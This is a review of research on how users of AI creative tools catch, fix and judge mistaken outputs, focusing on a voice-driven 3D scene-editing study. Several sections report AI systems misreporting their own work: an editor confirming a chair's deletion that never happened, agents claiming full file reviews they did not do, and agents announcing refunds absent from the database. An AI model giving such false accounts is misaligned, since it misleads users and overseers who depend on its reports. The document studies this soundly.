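# How people using AI creative tools notice, fix and judge mistaken outputs

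## What counts as an error, and how noticing, fixing and trust are measured

AI creative tools let people write stories, edit video, furnish 3D scenes, analyse data and build apps by describing what they want in ordinary language. Each tool uses a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Many users are end users, meaning they use the tools for their own purposes and have no training in programming or machine learning. The tools make errors, and end users usually have only the output and any accompanying message to judge by.

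A system's message about an edit can differ from the actual result. In *A Taxonomy of Confabulations and the Perception-Reality Gap*, Chen and Kristensson (2026) had 24 non-experts edit 3D scenes by voice in virtual reality. One participant tried to delete a chair from an office scene. A message confirmed the deletion, but the chair remained. Another participant received confirmation of an undo that never took effect.

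This can happen because of how the system works. A speech recogniser turns the spoken request into text. The program then builds a prompt from the request, the objects the user has selected and, where relevant, a structured description of the scene and a history of earlier edits. The model (GPT-5.2, from OpenAI) returns a message for the user and, if it makes a change, a structured description of the altered objects. Scripts in the game engine then display the message and apply any change.

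Errors can occur at any of these steps. In Chen and Kristensson's study, the recogniser sometimes cut a command short, and the model acted on the fragment. The prompt left out the positions of buildings that the user had not selected, so the model placed new buildings on top of old ones. The model often interpreted directions such as "forward" using the scene's fixed coordinates, when the user meant the way they were facing. Sometimes the edit failed to go through. No step in this pipeline compares the message with the scene, so the user can get a message that a chair has been removed when it is still there.

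### Kinds of error

In *Co-audit*, a Microsoft Research paper on tools for double-checking AI output, Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues (2023) define a mistake as any part of a response that does not match the user's intent. This includes a summary that omits an important point, a wrong sum and a picture of a hand with six fingers. Chen and Kristensson sort their 3D editor's errors, which they call confabulations, into nine types. Grouping errors by what a person would have to look at to catch them is coarser, but it carries over better from one tool to another.

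The user has to look outside the conversation to catch a false statement about the world. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that names the first person to travel to Mars. This is a hallucination in the narrow sense of invented content presented as real.

A user can notice a departure from the instruction by comparing the output with the request. In another of Alansari and Luqman's examples, a user supplies a sentence about plastic pollution, asks for an Arabic translation and gets a different English sentence about plastic. They call this hallucination too, which is a broad use of the word, since the English sentence may be true.

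Identifying a false report of what a tool did requires checking the tool's own records, or the file or scene it was supposed to change. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave file-review tasks to twelve models working as agents, meaning programs that carry out a job over many steps, and compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. In 67.9% of runs, the agent did not open every file. About 80% of those incomplete runs ended in a misleading report. In 52.8% of them the report explicitly claimed a full review, and in 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. The standard was lenient, because a single distinctive line from a file was enough to count the file as opened.

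Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied simulated customer service, where an agent might announce a refund that the database does not contain. Agents made such false claims in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of things. Advani acknowledges that one such setting cannot show that the independent check made the difference. None of these agents were creative tools, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a video editor or a writing assistant misreports its work, but they do show that the problem persists in recent models.

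The categories overlap. The undeleted chair was both a departure from the instruction and a false report, which makes it a silent failure, meaning an error accompanied by a message saying or implying that the tool carried out the request. A false report can also accompany good work, since an agent that claims a complete review but skips a file may still find every problem worth finding. In Smyth and colleagues' test, however, the agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of those that opened everything.

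### When the user wants an invention

In fiction and design, false statements are often intentional, and even a departure from the instruction can be welcome. *When Teams Embrace AI* (2025) describes two people who received a picture of a broken moon, which their prompt had not mentioned. They liked it and put it in their final submission. Another pair could not at first see why an image differed from their idea, then decided that it matched the lines of the poem they were working from.

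Gordon and colleagues allow for this. A user who checks a response may be satisfied, find a mistake, or conclude that the original intent needs changing. But a researcher who strictly compared the prompt with the picture would have scored the broken moon as an error.

Pilcher and Tütüncü (2025), in *Purposefully Induced Psychosis (PIP)*, go further and propose treating hallucination as creative material. They fine-tuned a small open model on 5,000 examples of surreal and metaphorical writing (one prompt is about what a supernova tastes like) and connected it to a mixed-reality display that turns its answers into floating objects. They argue that users who ask for invention have consented to it and so are not deceived, just as a theatre audience is not deceived by an illusion it has agreed to.

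Pilcher and Tütüncü also limit their proposal to uses that people have consented to. They want clear labels and separate modes for imaginative and factual output, and they exclude fields such as law and medicine. Their evidence is thin. It comes from ten early users, some of whom described being nudged in useful directions, and includes no quantitative test.

Even if the argument is right about content, it doesn't excuse false reports about what the tool did. A writer who enjoys an impossible moon still needs to know whether the tool changed the chapter. The argument also doesn't excuse every mistake inside a story, since Gordon and colleagues count a narrative that mixes up its characters or timelines as faulty. Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by giving participants a fixed target, such as the picture of a furnished office that Chen and Kristensson's participants had to reproduce. This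 makes errors countable but removes much of the freedom that makes the work creative.

### From noticing to repair

Noticing means realising that something is wrong. Locating means finding which part is wrong and, ideally, what caused it. Repairing means getting a result that does what the user wanted, whether by rewording the request or by fixing the output by hand. People can manage one of these and fail at the next. If a user tells the tool to remove a chair and the chair stays, the error is obvious, but its cause is harder to find: the recogniser may have misheard, the model may have picked a different chair, or a correct edit may have failed to run. Repeating the command more clearly helps if the recogniser misheard, but may do nothing if the edit failed to run.

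The psychologist Donald Norman named these difficulties in the 1980s, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) summarises his terms. The gulf of execution is the gap between wanting something and knowing how to make the system do it. The gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of interpreting the result and telling whether it worked.

Plain language seems to shrink the gulf of execution, since anyone can type a sentence, but the user still has to decide what to type. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent addition to Norman's two gulfs, the "gulf of envisioning". The user must write a prompt for a very flexible tool when their own aim may still be vague and the output is hard to predict.

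The gulf of evaluation may well have widened. In an example from *Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* (2026), a designer asks for a "professional dashboard" and gets one in a dark theme. The picture alone doesn't show whether the dark theme came from the word "professional", a common pattern or chance, so the designer doesn't know which word to change. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026), which follows people building software with AI, argues that users differ most in evaluation. One user could not turn a colleague's observation into an instruction, and another could not work out what the project had contained when it last worked. This claim is based on individual cases, so it is better treated as a hypothesis than as a measured result.

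Some tools are meant to narrow both gulfs with an intermediate representation, such as a plan, a storyboard or a restated command, which the user can read or edit between making the request and getting the finished output. Testing whether this helps requires counting the errors people catch with and without it.

### Counting errors and misplaced trust

In an invented example, a tool makes 100 edits, 20 of which are wrong. The user flags 12 edits as wrong, 8 of them correctly, and accepts the other 88.

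| | Wrong edits | Correct edits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Accepted | 12 | 76 | 88 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of actual errors that the user noticed (8 of 20, or 40%). The false alarm rate is the share of correct edits that the user flagged (4 of 80, or 5%). Neither rate means much alone, because a user who flags every edit scores 100% on both.

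Overreliance is accepting an output that is wrong, and this user did it 12 times. The user also made the opposite error, rejecting correct output, 4 times. Of the 88 accepted edits, 12 are wrong and 86.4% are right. If the user believes that 95% of them are right, that belief is 8.6 percentage points too high. This gap is a measure of trust calibration, which is how closely a person's trust matches how often the tool is right. The gap depends on how the question is worded. If the user had given the same 95% for the tool's edits in general, before any checking, the right comparison would be the 80% of all edits that are right, and the gap would be 15 points.

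Some studies measure detection by counting people instead of errors. Chen and Kristensson's detection rate is the share of participants who encountered a given type of error and afterwards reported that type in a questionnaire. Someone who noticed only one of ten misplaced buildings would count as a success, so the rate can be high even when participants miss most of the errors.

### Stated trust, acceptance and memory

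The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people how much they trust a tool. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 63 people briefly tried a system that summarises research literature and rated how much they would trust its reports without further human checking. Twenty-two gave a high rating and 19 a low one. The paper warns against treating the ratings as evidence that people would actually skip the check.

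The warning is sound, because trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students who had little trust in AI explanations but relied on them anyway, because the tool was available at any hour and nobody would judge them for asking. One said, "I use it way more than I probably should". Eight interviews cannot show how common this is, but they do show that a person can have little trust in a tool and still use it heavily.

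In a larger experiment, Anthis and colleagues showed 577 people a diagram-drawing tool that failed on either simple or complex diagrams, then let them bid real money for a chance to use it. Which type of diagram the tool failed on made no significant difference to the bids, but it made a small difference to questionnaire answers about how well AI would serve them. Whether a study finds an effect of failing on simple diagrams can therefore depend on whether it measures bids or questionnaire answers.

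Behavioural measures are ambiguous too. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) classified what users wrote next in 489,283 exchanges with chatbots. Where there was a claim to check, 28.7% of replies disputed it or asked for support. The rest were counted as accepting, which means only that the user carried on without a visible objection. A user who confirmed the answer in another browser tab looks the same in the log as one who never thought about it.

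Experiments can do better by controlling which outputs are wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people accept correct advice and reject incorrect advice. Twenty had participants answer first, then see the AI's advice and decide whether to change their answer. This distinguishes people the advice misled from people who had already made the same mistake. The procedure works badly for creative work, because a person who asks for a storyboard has no storyboard of their own to compare it with.

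Memory is the least dependable of the three. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users of AI agents, mostly professionals who used them constantly, to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific failure. The participants then read short scenarios, each showing one kind of failure, and said whether they had encountered it. Of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology, 13 said they had encountered it, but nobody had named it unprompted. Across all 23 kinds of failure, how often people recalled one did not correlate with how often they recognised it. Recognising a scenario also depends on memory, so even the prompted answers are not a record of what happened.

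Chen and Kristensson did have such a record. In the scene with the most errors, a city district, participants estimated a median of 4 errors, while the logs showed a median of 10.5. Participants who encountered more errors there did not reliably report more, although 24 participants may have been too few to detect a moderate link.

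## Which errors people notice when they edit 3D scenes by voice

By comparing their logs with what participants reported after each scene, Chen and Kristensson could also examine which kinds of error people noticed.

The 24 participants were aged 20 to 52. The paper calls them non-experts, although half described themselves as experienced with 3D scenes, which included design software and video games. Each participant worked in three scenes. In the office, they added and moved furniture to match a picture. In the loft, they changed the materials of a living room to suit a style described in words, such as "sea blue". In the city, they filled a marked region with buildings to make a residential, commercial or industrial district. Each scene had a short practice and two trials of up to four minutes, followed by a questionnaire.

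### What users could and could not see

Suppose a participant selects an empty part of the city and says, "Add some houses here." The speech recogniser turns the words into text, and a simple program searches the text for set patterns to work out the type of request. That type determines which extra information goes into the prompt for GPT-5.2, such as a list of available objects or the participant's position and viewing direction. The model receives and returns scene data as JSON, a text format that here lists each object with properties such as its position and material.

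Participants saw the model's message, the recogniser's transcript of their request, a list of selected objects and the scene itself, but not the JSON. Someone who saw a house in the middle of a road could tell it was in the wrong place, but not whether the model had miscalculated the position or lacked information about what was already there. If the house was far outside the region, they might not see it at all.

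### The nine types of error

The study produced 1,612 exchanges, each a spoken request and the system's response. The researchers compared each request with the system's message and a replay of the edit, and found at least one error in 437 exchanges (27.1%). The rate was 24% in the office (149 of 609), 11% in the loft (44 of 402) and 41% in the city (244 of 601). The paper doesn't report how often independent coders agreed. This matters most in the loft, where judging whether a colour suits a style depends partly on taste.

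The nine types fall into three groups: errors about space, errors about meaning and errors in carrying out an action. The table shows how many exchanges contained each type, and one exchange could contain several.

| Group | Type of error | Example | Office | Loft | City |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | Placement | A building stands on a road | 76 | 0 | 223 |
| Space | Frame of reference | "Forward" sends an object backward | 28 | 0 | 5 |
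| Space | Orientation | Chairs do not turn to face each other | 13 | 0 | 1 |
| Meaning | Undisclosed misinterpretation | The model acts on half a sentence | 6 | 23 | 4 |
| Meaning | False claim about the scene | "Already done", when it is not | 7 | 4 | 19 |
| Meaning | Undisclosed missing information | The model picks the wrong chairs because it has no data on their size | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Meaning | Material or style | "Lighter blue" becomes white | 0 | 11 | 0 |
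| Action | Scope | The edit changes too many or too few objects | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Action | Failed execution | A "deleted" chair is still there | 8 | 1 | 0 |

Placement errors were the most common, occurring in 299 of the 437 faulty exchanges, and every participant encountered them. In the city scene, the system put buildings on roads or boundaries in 117 exchanges, outside the marked region in 115 and on top of other objects in 59.

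In 30 exchanges, the model reversed directions because it applied the scene's fixed coordinates to words like "forward". Including the viewing direction in the prompt did not reliably prevent these errors. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) describes a similar weakness in text-only tests. Most of the models handled compass directions fairly well, but mixed up the axes when directions depended on which way someone was facing. One answer described a traveller as facing −Y "with +Y to our right", although +Y would be directly behind.

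The most common misinterpretation involved materials whose names ended in "_st", the developers' suffix for semi-transparent versions. The model had no information about what the suffix meant, so it treated these materials as stylistic variants and applied them without indicating any uncertainty. This happened in 20 exchanges and affected half the participants. Nobody outside the development team could have guessed the cause, and a semi-transparent surface in a restyled living room may well look like a design choice.

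In 28 exchanges, 18 of them in the city, the model falsely replied that the requested edit was already done. Typically, it had placed a building outside the region, and when the participant asked it to move the building inside, it replied that the building was already there and changed nothing. In another two exchanges, the message described a different edit from the one the system had made. Including the nine failed executions, the system gave a plainly false report about the scene or its own action in at most 39 exchanges, or 2.4% of the total.

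Silent failures were more common than explicit false statements, because a reply can imply success without stating it. Chen and Kristensson also count reversed directions, undisclosed misinterpretations and missing information as silent failures when a confident message accompanies the wrong edit.

Newer models still make these errors, but less often. On tasks that involved editing scenes from instructions in *ReWorldBench* (2026), a test of 3D reconstruction and editing, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.08 and GPT-6 Astra scored 63.76. In a separate layout task, every model was worse at obeying physical constraints than at matching the reference layout. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95 at recognising impossible requests, and no other model scored above 50.

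A better model also can't use information that the surrounding program leaves out. *EditPPT* (2026) examines a slide-editing tool called TTYS, which does not give the model any text inside grouped shapes. Using the model gpt-6-sol, TTYS failed to edit 180 of the 186 grouped shapes it should have changed. EditPPT's own program changed 179 with the same model. Across the whole test, TTYS missed 261 of 1,720 slides, and more than half of those misses came in tasks that finished without an error message. The city scene had the same kind of problem because the program left out the positions of unselected buildings.

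### How many errors people remembered

After each scene, participants estimated how many errors they had encountered across the two trials. They also rated their workload and how much they trusted the system to make edits correctly. Those who had noticed an error also rated how much errors disrupted the task.

| | Office | Loft | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median errors in the log | 6 | 1 | 10.5 |
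| Median errors remembered | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Correlation between logged and remembered errors | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| Mean trust (1 to 7) | 4.67 | 5.62 | 3.67 |
| Mean workload (1 to 10) | 4.13 | 2.88 | 4.76 |
| Mean disruption (1 to 7) | 3.96 | 3.36 | 5.30 |

In all three scenes, people remembered significantly fewer errors than the log contained. Participants who encountered more errors in the loft also tended to remember more, but the correlations in the office and city were not statistically significant. Chen and Kristensson conclude that awareness "saturates", meaning that people keep track of errors only when they are rare.

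The median number of errors participants remembered doubled from the office to the city, while the median number logged rose by 75%. Participants remembered about a third as many errors as the log contained in the office and slightly more than a third in the city. These medians don't really fit the idea that awareness saturated, because the remembered number should then have levelled off as errors became more common.

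The weak correlations are also imprecise. With 24 people, a correlation of 0.30 is compatible with true values from about −0.1 to 0.6, so the city data can't rule out a fairly strong link. The evidence that people undercounted in every scene is stronger than the evidence that their attention failed at some level of error.

Some of the undercount may arise because the log includes every faulty exchange, while a participant who spent four exchanges trying to get one building off a road may have remembered a single problem. Such repetition is likely with GPT-5.2. *Scene-Designer* (2026), which examines how the model builds scenes on its own, found that even fairly simple errors could take an excessive number of corrections. The false "already done" claims in the city also typically followed an earlier misplacement, so one visible problem produced at least two faulty exchanges.

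Forgetting may also contribute to the gap between logged errors and participants' estimates. A participant could notice a reversed chair, fix it within seconds and forget it before filling in the questionnaire, so their estimate would leave out an error that was in the log.

### Which types people identified

The questionnaire also asked which kinds of error had occurred. Of the participants who encountered spatial errors, 19 of 23 in the office (83%) and 21 of 24 in the city (88%) reported them. Participants were less likely to report interpretation errors. Of those who encountered them, 7 of 12 in the loft (58%) and 2 of 6 in the office (33%) did so. Every other type affected at most three people in any one scene, too few to say much about how often people notice them.

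Chen and Kristensson take this to mean that people readily notice spatial violations in virtual reality but often miss errors of meaning. But these are detection rates per person, and people had many more chances to notice a spatial error. Placement errors alone occurred in about nine exchanges per participant in the city, while participants in the loft who encountered any misinterpretations had about two each.

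Suppose people have only a 20% chance of noticing each spatial error, independently of the others. Someone who meets nine of them then has an 87% chance of noticing at least one. With two interpretation errors, the chance of noticing each would have to be about 35% to reach the observed 58%. People would then be better at noticing each individual interpretation error, even though fewer of them reported the type. The questionnaire therefore can't establish which kind of error is easier to see. These figures are not estimates of what happened, because real errors aren't independent, and someone who has seen one building on a road will probably look for others.

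False alarms further weaken the office figure. In the office scene, 3 of the 18 people who had met no interpretation error (17%) reported one anyway, compared with 2 of the 6 people who had met one. Groups this small could easily differ that much by chance. In the city scene, 7 of 21 people (33%) reported interpretation errors that were not in the log.

Experiments that control what people see give better evidence of a difference between kinds of error. Deng (2026), in *Attention Capture Is Not Detection*, showed 59 people photographs and asked whether AI had altered each one, while a webcam tracked their gaze. The edits varied in size and plausibility. In one photograph, for example, the edit replaced a dog with either a cat or a toaster. Large edits took up about 60% of viewing time and small ones about 16%. Plausibility had no detectable effect on where people looked, but it did affect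 whether they recognised an edit as fake, and they could look straight at a plausible one and still accept the picture as real.

That would help explain why people catch a building in a road more easily than a semi-transparent cabinet. Anyone can see that the building is out of place, but recognizing the cabinet as a mistake requires knowing what the participant asked for. Deng's viewers had no request to compare with the picture, though, so in this respect their task was harder than judging an edit they had just requested.

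Spatial errors are not always obvious. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?*, Do, Mirani and colleagues (2026) had 30 novices revise AI-written descriptions of videos for blind and low-vision audiences. In one draft, the instruction was to turn a sheet of paper 45 degrees, but the video showed a 90-degree turn. Only 1 of 13 editors corrected it. Another draft described a circle as being around the wrong part of a neuron, and 2 of 15 editors revised the description. Both sentences sound reasonable until someone compares them carefully with the video.

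Do and colleagues also found some evidence that frequent errors make individual errors harder to notice. Two draft descriptions of a cooking video left out a prominent on-screen instruction to add baking powder. Five of the 8 people who edited the better draft restored it, compared with only 1 of the 6 who edited the weaker draft, which needed far more correction. When people wrote the description from scratch, 14 of 16 included the instruction. The groups are small, but these figures come from the finished text and don't depend on memory.

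Whether people notice an error also depends on what they are trying to do. *Instability and Information* (2015) summarises an earlier virtual-reality experiment in which people sorted blocks while the program sometimes changed a block's size. When size didn't matter for the task, 88% of participants never reported a change, even though the experimenters had asked them to report faults in the program. When people had to use the size after it changed, they detected about half the changes. Participants in the loft who were concentrating on colour may have had little reason to inspect transparency.

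### Missing buildings that were not missing

In the city scene, 11 of the 24 participants (46%) reported that the system had left out objects they had requested, but the log contained no omissions. All 11 reports therefore count as false alarms under the study's definition.

Many of them were probably responses to real errors. Six of the 11 people had encountered a false "already done" claim. Session notes also mention participants who never found buildings that the system had placed outside the region or among the sample objects. They noticed that a building they had requested seemed to be missing, but could not tell that it existed somewhere else.

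Chen and Kristensson wrote the questionnaire's list of error types before the study and worked out their nine types from the logs afterwards. The questionnaire had no item for false claims about the scene, failed executions, or material and style errors. Two of those three types are the clearest silent failures in the study. A participant who noticed that an "already done" message was false could not report it as a false message, and may have ticked "missing object" as the closest option. The study therefore can't show how often people catch false messages, although Chen and Kristensson are right that anyone who relied on the text alone would miss them.

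### Trust, workload and disruption

Participants trusted the system most in the loft and least in the city, the only two scenes between which trust differed significantly. Workload was significantly lower in the loft than in the other two scenes. Participants rated errors as significantly more disruptive in the city than elsewhere, but only those who had noticed an error rated disruption (23 in the office, 14 in the loft and 23 in the city).

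Chen and Kristensson suggest that people tolerate errors better when the task is about style, and that designers could make use of this. But their comparison doesn't isolate style, because the loft scene also had about a quarter of the city scene's error rate, a different mix of errors, and a task that involved no exact positions. Any of these differences could have raised trust or lowered workload. Even without errors, planning a district with the system might have been more tiring than recolouring a room.

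Separating these explanations requires varying one thing at a time. Anthis and colleagues did this in their diagram experiment by assigning the error rate independently of whether the errors fell on simple or complex diagrams. The average bid to use the tool fell from 27 cents after a 10% error rate to 24 cents at 30% and 21 cents at 50%. More frequent errors can therefore make people less willing to use a tool even when the task stays the same, so the city's error rate is a plausible cause of its low trust score. The size of that effect in virtual reality is unknown.

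### Can users be left to catch the errors?

Chen and Kristensson conclude from the undercounting that user vigilance is "structurally unreliable" and that the system must do the checking. Their data support a narrower claim, that users don't reliably remember what went wrong. A person can notice each error as it happens and still misjudge how many there were several minutes later.

Errors that remain in finished work are stronger evidence because they don't rely on questionnaires or memory. In an earlier study of scene editing, *Analyzing Multimodal Interaction Strategies for LLM-Assisted Manipulation of 3D Scenes* (Chen, Grubert and Kristensson, 2024), 12 people changed the colours and materials of objects in a living room until they were satisfied that it matched a target. When they stopped, an average of 4.58 colours or materials were still wrong in the first task and 1.83 in the second.

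This measure is ambiguous because a leftover difference might be a mistake by the system, a change the participant forgot to request, or a known problem they could not fix. One object, a patterned carpet, was deliberately hard to describe. Results also varied widely between participants, which the averages do not show. In the second task, eight participants matched the target exactly and a ninth was off by a single setting. The other three accounted for nearly all the remaining errors. In the first task, none of those three had used bulk commands, such as selecting every blue object and changing them together. Most participants could therefore finish a short task accurately once they had found an efficient way to work.

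People are worse at noticing errors that leave no visible trace. In *Vibe Visualizing*, Lee, Ward and colleagues (2026) observed 20 people without training in data visualisation as they made 178 charts with ChatGPT. Coders judged 42 of the charts unusable or difficult to use. Participants tried to verify the data behind a chart only three times across 60 sessions, and they mostly reacted after something looked wrong. Two of them got almost identical line charts of film budgets and earnings. Neither chart looked broken, but they showed opposite trends because ChatGPT had used yearly averages for one and yearly totals for the other. Even visible problems were hard to fix, as 11 of 16 attempts to remove clutter failed.

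These studies support adding automatic checks, because people predictably miss errors that look plausible or that they have no reason to inspect. The studies don't show that people stop noticing once errors become frequent. Testing that would require planting known errors at different rates within the same task and having participants flag each one as they see it.

### Checks before and after an edit

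Chen and Kristensson propose four changes but tested none of them. Before each exchange, the system would compare the actual scene with the model's earlier claims. It would flag internal names such as those ending in "_st" as unfamiliar instead of guessing at their meaning. It would interpret words like "forward" from the user's current viewpoint. Before a bulk edit, it would highlight the objects it was about to change so the user could correct the selection.

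The paper links these proposals to 28, 20, 30 and 12 faulty exchanges respectively. Even if all four worked perfectly on those errors, they would cover at most 90 of the 437 faulty exchanges, about a fifth. Most placement errors, by far the most common type, would remain. Rechecking the scene could address many more errors if the check also covered overlaps and boundaries.

Other scene editors already include checks of this kind. *Edit-As-Act* (2026) tests the geometry at every step of an edit and rarely introduces collisions. *HOG-Layout* (2026) optimises the layout as part of editing. In its tests, additions and deletions always succeeded and caused no collisions, but only 80% of moves succeeded, and 10% of the scenes edited this way contained a collision. Neither result shows what happens when people make a series of vague spoken requests, but software can catch many of the errors that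 were most common in the city.

The check has to look at the scene itself. Asking a second model to read the conversation would be a poor substitute, because Advani found that language-model judges treated an agent's confident closing message as evidence that it had finished the job. In a test using everyday apps, false claims of completion accounted for 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signalled they were done.

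A scene's geometry doesn't show whether the user wanted a warmer colour or meant a different chair. To notice these errors, the user has to compare the edit with what they intended, and the system can make that comparison easier. Participants in *From Semantic Editing Intentions to Persistent Parametric Controls for AI-Assisted Image Editing* (2026) described switching between the picture before and after an AI edit to see what had changed. A written summary of the request may be less useful for this. In *Say It or Grab It?*, Elahimanesh, Evangelista Belo and colleagues (2026) built a voice-controlled mixed-reality interface that summarises its interpretation of the request, but their 24 participants still often refined or replaced a command after experiencing the result.

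Showing the result in advance is closer to the proposed highlighting, and it resembles the sketches and draft images used in other 3D tools. In *Beyond Conversations*, Chen, Gomaa and colleagues (2026) tested such previews with 24 people who reshaped a 3D object by voice to match a target. One version of the system applied every request directly. A second asked a clarifying question when a request was ambiguous. A third asked the question and offered several possible edits, each with a small picture and a 3D preview laid over the object.

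Participants needed an average of 8.2 rounds of conversation with previews, compared with 12.3 when the system applied requests directly and 14.3 when it only asked questions. Their progress was steadier with previews than with direct edits. The closest match they achieved did not differ significantly between the three versions, although the study was too small to show that accuracy was equal. Some participants said the previews let them double-check an edit before accepting it. Participants had mixed views of the version that only asked questions, partly because it used technical terms they did not know.

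The experiment did not measure whether previews help people catch errors. The system showed previews only when the model, GPT-4o, classified a request as ambiguous. If the model had misread "_st" as a style without classifying the request as ambiguous, the system would have applied the material without a preview.

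## Giving instructions without knowing what the tool can do

Participants in Chen and Kristensson's city scene did not know that the program left out the positions of unselected buildings. People often use AI tools without knowing the tool's capability boundary, the line between requests it can and can't carry out. When an instruction fails, they have to guess whether to reword it, try another approach or give up.

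### Prompting habits in 2023 and since

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, an early study of how people write prompts (instructions for a language model), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023) asked ten people to create a tutorial chatbot. Participants used BotDesigner, a program that let them build the chatbot from plain-language instructions alone and test how it handled unexpected messages. The study used GPT-3, a model several generations behind today's. Four participants were professional programmers, three were amateur programmers and three had little or no programming experience, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, an interview with co-author Qian Yang. Most were therefore better prepared than a typical end user.

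Participants made little systematic progress. They tried whatever phrases came to mind and tended to judge a prompt from one success or failure. They also wrote as if addressing a person. Repeating an instruction such as "be succinct" three times made GPT-3 more likely to follow it, but participants were reluctant to do this even after the researchers explained it, because it felt impolite.

Judging a prompt from a single result is risky because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt works 80% of the time and another works 50% of the time. If a user tries each once, the better prompt does better only 40% of the time. The two tie 50% of the time, and the worse prompt does better 10% of the time.

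People in later studies still experiment without much method. For *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser to look up information and plan a trip. Almost all had their own prompting strategy, but the strategies conflicted. Some wrote as much detail as possible, while others kept prompts short because they thought the model missed details in long ones. They had learned mostly by trial and error, and nobody mentioned using Microsoft's guidance.

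Some participants still wrote to Copilot as they would to a person. It is less clear whether people still judge a prompt from one result, but Seymour and colleagues found that participants commonly expected the same question to get the same answer later, provided that Copilot's sources had not changed. Someone who believes this has little reason to try a prompt twice.

These findings may be older than the publication date suggests, because several participants listed Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in early 2024, among the assistants they had used. Addressing a model as a person may also be less of a disadvantage than it was with GPT-3, since newer models need fewer tricks such as repetition.

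### Using an assistant like a search engine

People also bring habits from other software. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong*, Khurana, Subramonyam and Chilana (2024) asked 16 people without AI expertise to complete tasks in PowerPoint and Excel with help from two assistants. The tasks included building an animated project timeline in PowerPoint and predicting sales from income in Excel using linear regression. The assistants gave instructions but did not operate the software.

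The baseline assistant was a version of ChatGPT that used GPT-4. The other, SoftAIBot, used the same model but also retrieved relevant passages from the software's documentation. After each prompt, it suggested improvements and offered a rewritten version that the participant could use directly. Each participant completed two tasks with each assistant.

| | ChatGPT | SoftAIBot |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of advice, PowerPoint | 37.5% | 64.4% |
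| Accuracy of advice, Excel | 45% | 65.7% |
| Average share of task completed, PowerPoint | 35% | 45% |
| Average share of task completed, Excel | 40% | 55% |

SoftAIBot's advice was significantly more accurate, but participants didn't complete significantly more of the tasks with it, and nobody fully finished any task. Khurana and colleagues conclude that the better advice did not affect completion. That conclusion is too strong, because completion was higher with SoftAIBot in both programs, with a nearly significant difference in Excel (p = 0.07), and a study of 16 people could easily miss a modest benefit.

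Ten participants began with the kind of query they would type into Google, such as how to animate in PowerPoint. One said that the assistant relied on keywords, so it was easiest to start with something vague and refine it. This works well enough with a search engine, which returns a page of results to choose from, but the assistants returned one set of instructions based on whatever the prompt included. Four participants pasted the whole task description, which also worked poorly.

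Eleven people struggled because they did not know the software's terms. One described a visual effect using words like "flip" and "move" without knowing whether those words meant anything in PowerPoint. People who ask for spreadsheet calculations in plain language have a similar problem, since they need words that match the operations the system can perform.

SoftAIBot's suggestions were meant to help with this, but only five participants used them. Others said it was faster to revise their own prompts, and seven were confident they already knew how to write prompts. Because so few participants used the suggestions, the documentation probably explains most of SoftAIBot's advantage, although the study didn't test the two features separately.

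Only two participants broke a task into steps, and both got the instructions they wanted. One asked how to make the shapes for the timeline and then how to animate them. Two people are too few to show that this method caused the better result, and they may have known PowerPoint better than the others. It's still plausible that the method helped, because the user can check the result of a small request before moving on.

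### How artists explain a picture they didn't want

In *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation*, Liu, Kwan and colleagues (2026) studied 11 visual artists and six art enthusiasts. Fourteen of the 17 had used an AI image tool before, and ten agreed at the start that they understood how such tools work internally.

Their explanations were often wrong. Five thought the tool searched the web and combined the pictures it found, and another five thought it retrieved pictures from an existing dataset. An image generator actually learns statistical patterns from a very large set of labelled images and uses them to produce a new one. These ten people may not have been the same ten who had claimed to understand the tools, so the study doesn't show that the people who were confident were also the ones who were wrong.

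A wrong theory of how the tool works does not always hurt the user. One participant had no interest in the technical background because she thought knowing it doesn't produce better pictures. The theory starts to matter when the picture is wrong and the user has to decide what to change.

When participants could not explain a result, they often blamed the prompt and, indirectly, themselves. "It's all about the prompt", one said, adding that the AI had tried its best. Participants in the PowerPoint and Copilot studies also blamed themselves. They were sometimes right, but an image generator may also ignore part of a clear prompt, and its results vary by chance.

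To test whether a plain explanation would help, Liu and colleagues built Peek-Box, a comic-style guide that shows how changes to a prompt or setting affect the picture. One of its lessons is that the model may overlook details in a long prompt. Each participant completed four short tasks, two with the guide and two by experimenting on their own.

Nearly all participants said the guide helped them understand how the tool interprets input (16 of 17 for pictures made from text and 15 of 17 for pictures made from other images). On five-point scales, average satisfaction was higher with the guide than without it (3.91 versus 3.36), and average confusion was lower (2.33 versus 2.68). Confidence and enjoyment were similar with and without it.

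The study did not measure whether the guide led to better pictures, and the ratings are unreliable evidence of what participants experienced. One man reported no confusion after a task in which his first few pictures were missing their main subject, a cat. When the researchers asked about it, he admitted the task had been a little confusing.

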